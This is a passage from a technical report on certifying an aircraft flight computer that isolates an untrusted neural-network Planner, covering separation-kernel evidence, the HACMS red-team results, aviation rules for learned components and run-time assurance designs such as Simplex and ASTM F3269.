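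SYSGO said it continually renews its certificates with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. In 2019, the international group that recognises Common Criteria certificates introduced a five-year time limit. Renewal requires someone to look for new vulnerabilities, which is an advantage over a single thorough evaluation that nobody updates. But the Common Criteria let vendors define their own security requirements, so a current certificate may cover less than the old profile did. An assessor therefore has to read the security target, which states those requirements, as well as the assurance level.

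European researchers have tried to write a successor. *Report on PP interoperability*, by Schulz, Hohenegger and colleagues, describes a draft from the EU-funded certMILS project, with a basic profile and optional modules for different ways of dividing processor time. SYSGO contributed to this work, so it has an interest in it. The project surveyed developers, hardware makers, certifiers and others in late 2018, and only 12 people replied. They generally wanted a new profile, but the assurance levels they needed ranged from EAL3 to EAL7.

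Their comments show that the hardware problem has become much harder. One pointed out that many processors run other software at a higher privilege level than the kernel, and that the kernel has to trust this software but usually can't inspect it. Respondents also wanted the profile to cover devices that access memory on their own and side-channel attacks such as Spectre, which exploits the way processors run instructions ahead of time.

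### A red team with control of a partition

The best public evidence from attacks comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency. Its aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a "red team" of professional attackers tested both.

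On each aircraft, one computer flew the vehicle and another, the mission computer, handled communications and the camera. In the second phase, the developers put seL4 on the mission computer. One partition contained the security-critical software, and another ran Linux with unverified camera software to represent the old code that real projects can't afford to replace.

| Test | What the red team had | Outcome |
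|---|---|---|
| Original aircraft | Six weeks with the documents and source code | The team took over the quadcopter in flight. It could have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere. |
| Quadcopter after phase 1 | The same, for wireless attacks only | No break-in |
| Both aircraft after phase 2 | The same, plus administrator control of the Linux partition | The team couldn't leave the partition or disrupt the flight. |
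| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick | The attack compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft flew safely. |

The phase 2 test closely resembles the flight computer's problem. The attackers could run any code in the untrusted partition, and they knew the whole design. In one attack on the quadcopter in flight, they destroyed the camera software, but everything needed for flight kept working. DARPA was confident enough to repeat the attack on the helicopter with two test pilots on board.

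The result applies to the flight computer only with some qualification, because Phase 1 provides little evidence about partitioning. The quadcopter didn't yet run seL4, and its security came mainly from a programming language that prevents memory errors and from code that discarded unauthenticated messages.

In HACMS, the untrusted software never shared a processor with flight control. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, an operating system without a formal proof. They accepted this because the mission computer separated the flight computer from the outside world. HACMS therefore supports putting the Planner in a seL4 partition to control what it can communicate with. It provides much less evidence that the Planner and Control can safely share a core, since a program on the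 mission computer couldn't take processor time or cache space from flight control.

The programme also excluded some attacks. Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware worked correctly. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the seL4 proofs didn't cover timing channels, and radio jamming was out of scope. As with any penetration audit, six weeks without a break-in doesn't show that none is possible, but it is stronger evidence here because a proof gives an independent reason to expect the same result.

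Partitioning also couldn't protect the helicopter from data it was designed to accept. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the camera could guide the aircraft by locking on to a point on the ground, which the helicopter would then circle above. A compromised camera could misuse this permitted channel, so in phase 3 the developers added a geofence, a verified monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. Fisher and colleagues report that neither the camera nor the USB virus could make the helicopter leave that area.

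The red team's report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the developers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end. On one aircraft, the team managed to violate the geofence because the specification didn't match what people wanted. A ground vehicle crashed into obstacles because its software had a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down. Some users also believed that the verification tools guaranteed more than they did. Pike, one of the developers, similarly writes that the red team "mostly" found no vulnerabilities.

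These accounts are consistent. The partitions held in the reported tests, but the specification for the trusted software's checks failed. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* makes a related criticism of the quadcopter's autopilot, which rejected malformed messages but remained vulnerable to harmful ones in the correct format. The flight computer's Monitor has the same weakness. If its developers misjudge how sharply the aircraft can turn, it will approve a bad proposal even if the kernel works perfectly.

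### Known vulnerabilities

Partitioning products do have serious flaws. In avionics, for example, Zhao and colleagues found in a source code review that VxWorks 653 version 2.2 didn't check who owned a port or process.

There was a worse flaw in Xen, a widely used hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems on one machine) with an optional scheduler modelled on ARINC 653. In 2015 the Xen project disclosed that a mistake in checking memory tables let guest systems that used one of Xen's virtualisation methods take control of the whole machine. The mistake had been in the code for more than six years. It affected x86 processors but not Arm.

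Product names can also mislead. In 2019 the security company Armis disclosed 11 flaws in the network software of VxWorks, six of which could let a remote attacker run code. Wind River said that VxWorks 653, its partitioned avionics product, wasn't affected. An assessor who searched only for "VxWorks" might have wrongly rejected VxWorks 653 or missed another product that used the same network software.

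Some flaws are in the processor rather than the kernel. Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory on most Intel processors of the time, and operating system developers had to change how their kernels arranged memory. An evaluation finished in 2017 would have had no reason to test for Meltdown, so the age of a security evaluation matters even if neither the software nor the hardware has changed.

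### A checklist for the assessor

The assessor can compare the platform in the aircraft with the one in the documents, item by item.

| Item | Reason not to rely on the evidence yet |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor, board, number of active cores or cache settings differ from those in the evaluation. |
| Software version | The certificate covers an older release or a product with a similar name. |
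| Configuration | Nobody has compared the tables in the computer with the policy architecture, or the integrator has turned off some of the kernel's rules. |
| Devices | A driver or DMA device wasn't part of the evaluated system. |
| Assumptions about programs | The evaluation assumes well-behaved programs, and one partition contains the Planner. |
| Excluded attacks | The evaluation left out timing channels, hardware faults or physical access, and these matter on this aircraft. |
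| Neighbours in tests | Engineers tested the critical programs only beside empty or well-behaved partitions. |
| Permitted channels | Nobody has examined the harm that correctly formatted data could do. |
| Maintenance | The certificate has expired, or nobody has checked for new vulnerabilities since the approval. |

A difference between the evaluated configuration and the one in the flight computer doesn't prove that the boundary is weak, but the assessor can use it to decide what new evidence to request from the kernel's supplier or the integrator. For example, if the kernel was evaluated with the second-level cache off and the flight computer runs with it on, the supplier may need to repeat only the timing and covert-channel tests. If the flight computer uses a new multicore processor, most of the platform evidence has to be redone.

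## What aviation rules ask of a learned component

Approval of a kernel and its hardware covers the boundary of the Planner's partition but not the neural network inside it. If safety depends on what the network computes, regulators also want evidence about the network. Much of the evidence that DO-178C requires doesn't exist for a trained network, and ED-324, the standard meant to fill the gap, was still a draft in late October 2026.

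### The missing evidence

Under DO-178C, developers refine the system's requirements into requirements for each part of the program, write code to meet them and test it against them. An assessor can then check that every requirement has code and that every piece of code traces back to a requirement.

Traceability to requirements breaks down at the network's weights, because training sets them and nobody can tell which requirement a particular weight serves. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the SAE International and EUROCAE committee drafting that standard, describes a low-level design that a machine developed and that engineers can't trace directly to what the function needs.

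Coverage measures also stop being useful for neural networks. In ordinary code, a branch that no test reaches may contain unintended behaviour, so assessors ask how much of the code the tests exercised. In a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can therefore give 100% coverage.

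A learned component's specification is usually incomplete. Engineers often choose a neural network because they can't write down a rule for the right answer, such as when software must recognise a runway in fog. The training examples then serve as part of the specification, so a situation missing from the examples is also missing from the specification.

EASA wants applicants to cover the operational design domain, the full range of conditions in which the component is supposed to work. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing this range into boxes and checking the data in each one. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A network that estimates a helicopter's weight uses 14 flight parameters, and splitting each into just "low" and "high" gives 2^14 = 16,384 boxes,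 while the test set has 2,110 samples. The network also reads each parameter at 25 successive moments, and treating every reading separately gives 2^350 boxes, or about 10^105. Many of these combinations are physically impossible, but engineers have to show which ones.

Some writers trace the problem to unpredictability. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C assumes deterministic behaviour and that neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. That is misleading for a network that has stopped learning. As Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains, such a network always gives the same output for the same input. If it gets an input wrong once, it will get it wrong every time. What engineers don't know is which inputs those are and how often the aircraft will meet them:

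```
Probability of failure = the sum, over every input the network gets wrong,
                         of the probability of meeting that input
```

This probability depends on both the network and where the aircraft flies. If an airline moves the Planner from flat country to mountains, the Planner's failure rate can change even though its weights stay the same.

### Showing that the code matches the trained model

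The code that runs a neural network is much easier to certify than the network's behaviour. It consists mostly of multiplications and additions in fixed loops, which developers can specify and test under DO-178C. They also have to show that the flight computer reproduces the model they trained. Training uses different hardware and software, so the flight processor may round numbers differently or add them in a different order.

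Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, worked out how much difference is acceptable. The trained model's developers set a limit for each measure of error. The implementation can use whatever margin the trained model leaves:

```
average error of flight code  ≤  average error of trained model
                                 + largest difference between the two
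```

One of their networks, another helicopter weight estimator, had an average error of 0.053 on its own output scale, and the limit was 0.07. The flight code could therefore differ from the trained model by up to 0.017. The researchers repeated this for eight measures, and the strictest one allowed a difference of only 0.008. They then compared several versions with the trained model on 4,288 samples:

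| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |

AI accelerators often use low-precision formats such as bfloat16 to save time and memory. If the flight computer's designers moved the Planner to an accelerator, they would have to repeat this comparison.

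The samples don't prove that the difference stays small for every input, and the paper suggests a proof as future work. Even a perfect match shows only that the flight code behaves like the trained model, including any mistakes the model makes.

### The rules in autumn 2026

EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE International are jointly writing ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983. Their committee has existed since 2019, and publication has slipped repeatedly. An earlier version of EUROCAE's web page gave a target of 31 December 2025, and the committee's August 2025 slides gave June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The first ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments.

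The draft splits the work into two stages. Developers first define requirements, collect data, and train and check the model. They then implement the model under DO-178C and verify that the implementation preserved its performance. The draft treats the model and the code that prepares its inputs and outputs as one unit, the machine learning constituent.

Its first issue covers only models that developers train offline by supervised learning, from examples with known answers. It stops at Level C, so developers can't use it if the safety assessment gives a higher level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has no agreement on Levels A and B. The first issue also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. That would exclude the Planner at any level if its developers trained it this way. EUROCAE plans a study for June 2027 of what reinforcement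 learning would require.

EASA is writing rules and guidance at the same time. In November 2025, its Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 proposed general requirements for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it will at first limit how critical an AI system may be and won't permit learning during operation. Developers would have to retrain offline and introduce each new version as a controlled change.

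A second proposal is supposed to connect these requirements to the rules for each part of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) gave 2026 as its date. EASA's summary of its AI work for a September conference (EASA, 2026) doesn't list the proposal, and that month *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving toward such requirements.

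EASA also publishes concept papers to show applicants what evidence it expects while binding rules do not yet exist. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. This issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and facts) and "advanced automation", which may operate with no person present.

The FAA has no equivalent AI rules. It uses its existing certification process and settles new questions one project at a time. The first example was a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins deliberately chose a Level D function, and it agreed in writing with the FAA on what evidence would be enough, covering the network's design, intended conditions, training data and test results.

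The FAA is also uneasy about ED-324 because the draft concentrates on how developers build a model. It would prefer measurements of the finished model, including its expected error, sensitivity to small input changes and behaviour outside its intended domain. This objection seems reasonable, since a careful training process doesn't guarantee a good network, but measurements also have limits, especially for rare failures.

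None of these approaches lets a network keep learning in flight, at least at first. They offer less guidance on large generative models. ED-324's first issue covers only supervised learning, and EASA's September summary lists large language models among the emerging technologies to be discussed at its AI conference that month. *EASA AI Concept Paper*, a blog post, reports that Proposed Issue 03 brings large language models into scope, but a concept paper alone isn't a route to approval.

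Regulators allow protection outside the network. When developers can't fully explain a model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk, and it is considering run-time monitors as one way to comply. The ED-324 draft keeps the existing system-level safety process almost unchanged, so the same standards apply to partitions and monitors as for any other software.

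### How the function sets the level

A partition limits where a fault can spread, but it doesn't lower the software level of the function inside it, which depends on how that function's failure would affect the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA won't reduce a learned component's level just because it is a small part of a larger system. The FAA also gave Collins's network no relief for being a subcomponent.

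Pai's example is a network that detects "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. If it misses one, the crew gets no alert, but the pilot is still looking out of the window. The failure is therefore minor and is allowed a probability of up to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The same system can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that out of the analysis. Engineers would have to assess braking separately, even though it uses the same network and weights.

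The Planner's level depends on its role in the same way. The levels here are illustrative, since a real aircraft's safety assessment would set them:

| Planner's role | Effect of a bad or missing proposal | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser: the pilot sees each proposal and decides | Slightly more work for the pilot | D |
| Proposer: the Monitor checks each proposal, and Control can fly without any | Slightly more work for the crew, or no safety effect | D or E |
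| Sole source of commands: Control flies whatever it receives | The aircraft may hit the ground | A |

The kernel, partition and network could be identical in all three cases. When the Planner is the only source of commands, the partition still protects Maintenance's memory and Control's time slots, but it does not stop the fatal command, which arrives through a permitted channel. Adding the Monitor and making Control able to fly without proposals changes what a Planner failure can do to the aircraft. This can justify a lower level, provided the applicant shows that the Monitor catches every dangerous proposal.

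The flight computer's schedule lists no assurance for the Planner, which is acceptable only at Level E. If losing the Planner's proposals would add even slightly to the crew's workload, the failure is classified as minor and the Planner needs Level D evidence. That evidence would show that the Planner is reliable enough to be useful, but the aircraft's safety would still depend on the Monitor and Control, so the Planner would remain untrusted.

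Calling the Planner an adviser doesn't settle its level either. EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much and that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. If the pilot has four seconds to accept a proposal and no way to check it, the Planner is giving commands in practice, and the assessor should rate it as a component that gives commands.

EASA ranks AI systems from Level 0 to Level 3 by how much authority they have, on a scale separate from software levels. An adviser would be AI Level 1, and a Planner that flew without a pilot's involvement would be AI Level 3. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals above AI Level 1 before 2035.

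### Assuring the network itself

One response to the missing evidence is to replace it with new kinds of evidence. The case for this is strong when no conventional program can do the job, or when nothing outside the network could detect a wrong answer. It also gives developers a reason to improve the network rather than only protect the aircraft from it.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) shows what the evidence might look like. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so operators add up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload, and err on the heavy side. The paper's neural network instead estimates take-off weight from about 12 seconds of flight data, such as speed, altitude and engine power. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and help mechanics decide when to replace parts.

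The researchers assumed that the function would be at Level C. They couldn't specify the right output for each input, so they wrote statistical requirements and a few absolute ones:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average error below 3% of maximum take-off weight | 1.9% |
| Estimates explain more than 80% of the variation in true weight | 84.9% |
| 99% confidence that average error on new flights stays below 3.15% | Below 2% |
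| The smallest possible change in the inputs changes the output by less than 0.001 | Met with 16-bit integers and 32-bit floating point |
| No calculation overflows for any permitted input | Shown by a formal method |
| The flight code matches the trained model exactly | Met in 8 of 9 configurations |

An average error of 1.9% is 95 kg for a helicopter with a maximum take-off weight of 5 tonnes. The researchers got the confidence figure by drawing 10,000 random resamples from their test data and checking how much the average error varied.

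The researchers used interval bound propagation to rule out overflow. This method starts with the full range of permitted inputs and calculates the range of values each layer could produce. Some internal values in the original network had no upper limit, so the researchers added limits to its design. The network may then need further training to recover accuracy.

The one configuration that didn't match exactly used a processor instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, rounding once instead of twice. Disabling that instruction with a compiler option restored the match. The compiler settings are therefore part of the evidence, and changing them later could invalidate it.

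The design also stores the weights in a data file separate from the code, which DO-178C permits if the code works with any file that stays within stated limits. Developers can then retrain the network without changing or re-verifying the code, though they still have to repeat the accuracy tests. The Planner's developers could use the same arrangement.

This is careful work, but the researchers present it as a starting point for certification and report no approval. They measured how long the network took to run on two avionics processors and left worst-case timing, including interference from other cores, for a full project.

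The statistical requirements also leave an important gap, because a model with a low average error can still make a few large errors. In the 2025 study, the weight estimator's largest error on the test data was about ten times its average error. If the estimated weight were far too low, a terrain warning system might overestimate how fast the helicopter can climb. The confidence figure also holds only if future flights resemble the test data. The researchers plan a second model to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it uses unsupervised learning, which the first issue of ED-324 doesn't cover.

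Statistics become impractical at the higher levels. Pai notes that the standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities for ordinary software and rely on a rigorous development process instead. A network's developers can't supply much of that process evidence, so test results have to support more of the argument. If a component fails with probability p per hour, the chance that it gets through n hours of testing without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Engineers who want 95% confidence need this to be no more than 5%, which takes about 3/p hours:

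```
Minor failure,        limit 1 in 1,000 per hour:       3,000 hours
Catastrophic failure, limit 1 in a billion per hour:   3 billion hours,

or about 340,000 years
```

Simulation can speed this up, but the result then depends on how well the simulator matches real flight. Assuring the network itself therefore looks realistic for Levels C and D, but nobody has yet shown how to do it for a Planner that is the only source of commands.

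### Keeping networks out of safety functions

The most cautious position is to use learned components only where their failure can't affect safety. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes nearly this position. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people can't understand or track, are unsuitable for use on aircraft, in air traffic control and in maintenance. It accepts AI that supports analysis and improves efficiency, as long as humans make the decisions.

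This position has practical advantages. DO-178C requires almost nothing at Level E, so developers could use any training method, retrain every week and run a network too large to analyse. The existing evidence for partitioning would be enough to show that the network is isolated from other software. Applicants wouldn't have to wait for ED-324 or guess what EASA will accept.

The main drawback is losing safety improvements. EASA points out that some AI applications reduce risks in ways that conventional methods can't. A network that spots a "no entry" sign when the pilot is distracted could prevent an accident, but under this position no aircraft would have it. A function approved as having no safety effect can also acquire one later. If a fuel-saving suggestion proves right for years, crews may stop checking it, so airlines would have to monitor how crews actually use it.

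### Isolating the network and assuring what surrounds it

The flight computer's design lets the network influence the flight, but only through software that engineers can assure in the usual way. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents a related approach as a "safety-by-design" route to certifying neural networks.

This design's greatest advantage is that the strictest evidence requirements apply to ordinary code. The Monitor and Control need Level A assurance, and DO-178C already describes how to get it. Most of that evidence stays valid when the Planner changes. The assessor can also check whether a path would hit terrain without understanding why the Planner chose it.

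That last point limits where the approach works. Engineers can write down many of the conditions that make a flight path dangerous, such as flying too close to terrain or turning too tightly, even if they can't write a rule for choosing the best path. But a reliable check on a network that recognises signs in camera images would have to recognise the signs too. Similarly, a simple guard on the weight estimator could reject a weight below that of the empty helicopter or above the permitted maximum, but it couldn't detect a 300 kg error if the estimate stayed within those limits.

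EASA states in its September 2026 paper that aviation organisations' AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. This supports the principle of independent checking, but it concerns tools. It doesn't establish that a run-time monitor will lower the level of a component that helps fly the aircraft, so an applicant should settle that question with the regulator before building the Monitor.

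Isolation also doesn't improve the network's proposals. A Planner whose proposals the Monitor nearly always rejects is safe but useless, and if the crew has come to depend on it, frequent rejections add to their workload. The flight computer's designers should probably isolate the Planner and also borrow the weight estimator's methods for matching the flight code to the trained model and measuring the model's accuracy. At Level D this is modest extra work, and it would let them catch a bad retraining before the Monitor has to reject the resulting proposals.

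## Checking an AI component's output and taking over from it

If the Planner proposes a path into a hillside, the kernel delivers it intact because the channel is permitted. The Monitor has to reject the path, and Control has to fly the aircraft safely without it.

### Strict and safe protection

According to Rushby's slides, the regulators' Certification Authorities Software Team treats partitioning as just one way to protect components from each other. The limits of partitioning show in the team's distinction between strict protection (nothing component Y does affects component X's operation) and safe protection (nothing Y does affects X's safety properties).

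The kernel can come close to giving Maintenance strict protection from the Planner, because no channel connects them. Control can't have strict protection, since the aircraft would then never follow a proposal. It can have safe protection, but engineers must first write down the safety properties, such as a minimum distance from terrain, and then show that neither a series of proposals nor silence from the Planner can make Control violate them. The Monitor also needs safe protection, because it reads whatever the Planner sends and must still give a correct verdict on time.

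### The Simplex architecture

The usual protective design, called the Simplex architecture, combines an untrusted controller, a monitor, and a simpler fallback controller. The untrusted controller normally operates the system, and the fallback takes over when the monitor detects danger.

The Simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade control and radar systems safely while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) shows why factories needed it too. In one example, a research department improved a production process and proved that it worked in a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to change the control code had shut the process down.

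Running several copies of the software didn't solve this. Suppose three computers vote on every output. If engineers upgrade one, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty outputs outvote the correct one.

Sha and colleagues therefore judged a controller by its effect on the plant instead of comparing its outputs with another controller's. Two controllers may behave differently as long as both meet the same requirements. The new software could communicate with the rest of the system only through a trusted safety unit, which could lock it out. In a demonstration with an inverted pendulum, audience members edited the control software while it ran and inserted any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line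 control system upgrades*, applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing machine.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program only rearrange the list, not add, delete or change items, then run a quick check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the final answer is always correct, even if the fast program is malicious.

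Flight control is harder because there may be no way to check that a command is correct. Sha proposes checking where the command would take the system instead. The monitor rejects a command that might lead to instability and accepts any other. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight control software is new and complex, while its secondary software uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

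The fallback controller can be much less capable than the software it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that Simplex doesn't require the two to offer equivalent functions. The flight computer's fallback controller, which is part of Control, might only hold a safe altitude and heading while the pilot chooses a route.

Sha says that verifying such a design means checking that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly whatever the untrusted software does. A separation kernel and a fixed schedule provide most of the evidence for the first two. The third depends on the Monitor's rules and the fallback controller's design.

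### ASTM F3269

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The standard for it is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards body ASTM. It covers functions that lack the usual assurance evidence, including ones based on machine learning. ASTM wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind but expects parts of it to suit piloted aircraft.

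| Component in F3269 | What it does | On the flight computer |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the work without assurance | Planner |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data for errors and consistency | Part of the Monitor |
| Safety monitor | Detects dangerous behaviour and selects the source of commands | Monitor |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Part of Control |
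| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | Fallback controller in Control |

Everything except the complex function needs assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that these components need the assurance level that the complex function's job would require. If a wrong flight path could be catastrophic, the Monitor and Control must be assured to Level A.

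The standard uses two limits. Crossing the outer one means that the system has failed. The monitor reacts at an inner threshold, which leaves room for the recovery function to work. After a takeover, there are three possible outcomes:

- The aircraft returns inside the inner threshold, and the complex function may resume.
- The aircraft stays between the two limits, and the recovery function continues to fly it.
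- The aircraft crosses the outer limit despite the recovery function.

Designers also have to calculate where the protection works. They list the conditions in which some monitor can detect trouble and the conditions in which some recovery function can deal with it. The system has coverage only where the two overlap:

```
coverage = (conditions some monitor covers)
           ∩ (conditions some recovery function covers)
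```

If the Monitor's terrain map covers all of Europe but the fallback controller can't land, the flight computer has no coverage during landing. The designers then have to add a recovery function or forbid using the Planner during landing. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the same choice for any gap in coverage.

ASTM recommends partitioning for these systems and warns against substituting run-time assurance for good design of the complex function. Its main example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s. The unassured function in that system is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre and then returns control. This shows that a monitor can work without a model of how the monitored function makes decisions, as the Planner's monitor must.

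### A pendulum controlled from two virtual machines

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) combined Simplex with partitioning and tested the combination on a pendulum and a small rover. In both, a hypervisor called CLARE divided one AMD chip between two virtual machines. One ran a neural network on ordinary Linux, and the researchers treated everything in that machine as untrusted. The other ran the monitor and the fallback controller, and only it could reach the motors.

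A Furuta pendulum has a motor-driven horizontal arm with a rod that swings freely from its end. The controller balances the rod upright by moving the arm. The neural network had only 769 parameters and learned to balance the pendulum in simulation. Linux ran on three of the chip's processor cores, and the safe virtual machine ran a small real-time operating system called Erika3 on one.

Four numbers describe the pendulum's state, x: the two angles and how fast each is changing. The monitor combines them into an instability index:

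```
index = xᵀPx

If the index reaches 1:          the fallback controller takes over.
Once the index is below 0.1:     the network may take control again.
```

P is a fixed 4-by-4 matrix that weights each angle, speed and combination of them. The states with an index below 1 form an ellipsoid around the upright position. Nesti and colleagues estimated the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the pendulum's recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback controller can bring the rod upright again. Nobody can calculate that region exactly, so they chose a conservative estimate.

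If only the rod's tilt mattered and the index reached 1 at 10 degrees, the network could resume at about 3.2 degrees, where the index is about 0.1, because the index grows with the square of the tilt. Because the rule uses only the pendulum's state, engineers can replace the network without changing the monitor.

The monitor runs every 2 ms, and calculating the index took at most 0.4 microseconds. The monitor also checks that the network's latest command is fresh. In one test, the network's response to a strong push drove the pendulum toward instability. The fallback controller took over, steadied it and returned control to the network.

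The safe virtual machine sends the pendulum's state to Linux, where the network calculates a command to send back. The slowest of 10,000 measured round trips took 3.976 ms, only 0.024 ms less than the 4 ms control period, and a longer test might well find a slower one. The fastest took 0.289 ms, so the delay can vary widely under Linux. An occasional late command should be harmless here because the freshness check lets the monitor switch to the fallback controller.

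A more serious weakness is that the monitor checks the pendulum's current state, not the state the next command will produce. A bad enough command could take the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state in one step. Phan et al. (2019), who adapted Simplex to neural networks, address this with a rule that the monitor switches to the fallback controller if a command would lead, within one time step, to a state in which that controller might be unable to keep the system safe.

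Nesti and colleagues accept that guaranteeing stability requires such a prediction. They left it out because time and computing resources were limited, the ellipsoid was conservative, and the problem never occurred in their tests. They also simulated the fallback controller from sampled states on the ellipsoid's edge, varying the model by 5%, and found none from which it failed. This supports their choice of ellipsoid but doesn't cover the worst command a network could send, so the monitor needs the prediction on an aircraft, where the network is untrusted.

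### A rover under a simulated attack

The rover drives along a corridor about 20 m long with two turns and stops when its camera detects a QR code. Its LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses. The safe virtual machine reduces up to 300,000 LiDAR points per scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side. It sends these to the network, which returns a speed and a turning rate.

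The researchers couldn't easily write equations for every obstacle, so they replaced the ellipsoid with three safety zones:

| Zone | What the safe virtual machine does |
|---|---|
| Z1, farthest from the obstacle | Limits speed to 1.5 m/s |
| Z2 | Limits speed to 1 m/s |
| Z3, nearest | Stops the rover until a person allows the network to resume |

In the first test, the rover drove toward a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the zones slowed it in time to avoid a collision. In the next test, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within the LiDAR's 100 ms scan period.

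In the simulated attack, an outside user doubled the network's commands through the Linux machine's internet connection. The commanded speed is normally at most 1 m/s, so the limits in Z1 and Z2 have no effect. Under attack, it rose to as much as 2 m/s and the rover weaved from side to side, probably because the network had never been trained at that speed. The monitor cut the speed whenever the rover got too close to a wall, and the rover reached the QR code without an emergency stop.

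This was a mild attack. The researchers had built in the input that doubled the commands, and they admit it may not count as a proper cyberattack. They did not try to break out of the Linux machine or find the commands most likely to cause a crash. The test does show that the speed limits hold when the network commands higher speeds, which follows from giving the safe virtual machine sole control of the motors.

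The rover's safe side also falls well short of avionics standards. It ran a reduced version of Linux, the large robotics toolkit ROS 2, and ready-made drivers from the device makers. Nesti and colleagues chose Linux because it supports the LiDAR and the motors, and they report that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly. An assessor could hardly accept all this software at Level A. The pendulum's small operating system is a better model for the flight computer.

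Dividing the devices between the virtual machines took more work than expected. Each Ethernet and USB port had to belong to a single virtual machine, and the safe side needed two cores instead of one. Communication between the virtual machines was fast, with more than 99% of test messages making the round trip in 10 microseconds or less. The full control cycle met its 100 ms deadline in all 3,000 measurements.

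### A drone that checks permitted commands

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* applies the same principle to a drone's commands. It assumes an attacker who controls both the ground station and the drone's network software. Isolation can't stop harmful commands from the ground station, because the ground station is allowed to send commands. A checker alone isn't enough either, because the compromised network software could route commands around it.

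The design therefore uses both. seL4 confines the network software to one virtual machine. A second contains the flight control software and a checker called DATUM, which examines each command before the flight software gets it. The drone uses MAVLink, a common protocol with more than 300 commands, some of them dangerous at the wrong moment. The researchers tried three attacks that obey the protocol:

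| Attack | Why it works without the checker | What the checker requires |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit on how fast the drone may pitch | The software accepts up to 1,800 degrees per second, but 221 caused a crash when two other settings were high | The new limit must suit the other settings |
| Open the parachute during a climb | The software doesn't enforce its own documented conditions | The drone must not be climbing, among other conditions |
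| Send more waypoints than announced | The drone may store the extra ones and fly them on a later mission | The number must match the announcement |

The checker detected all three attacks, but the researchers had written its rules with those attacks in mind. They didn't measure how many other attacks it would miss or how often it would block a good command.

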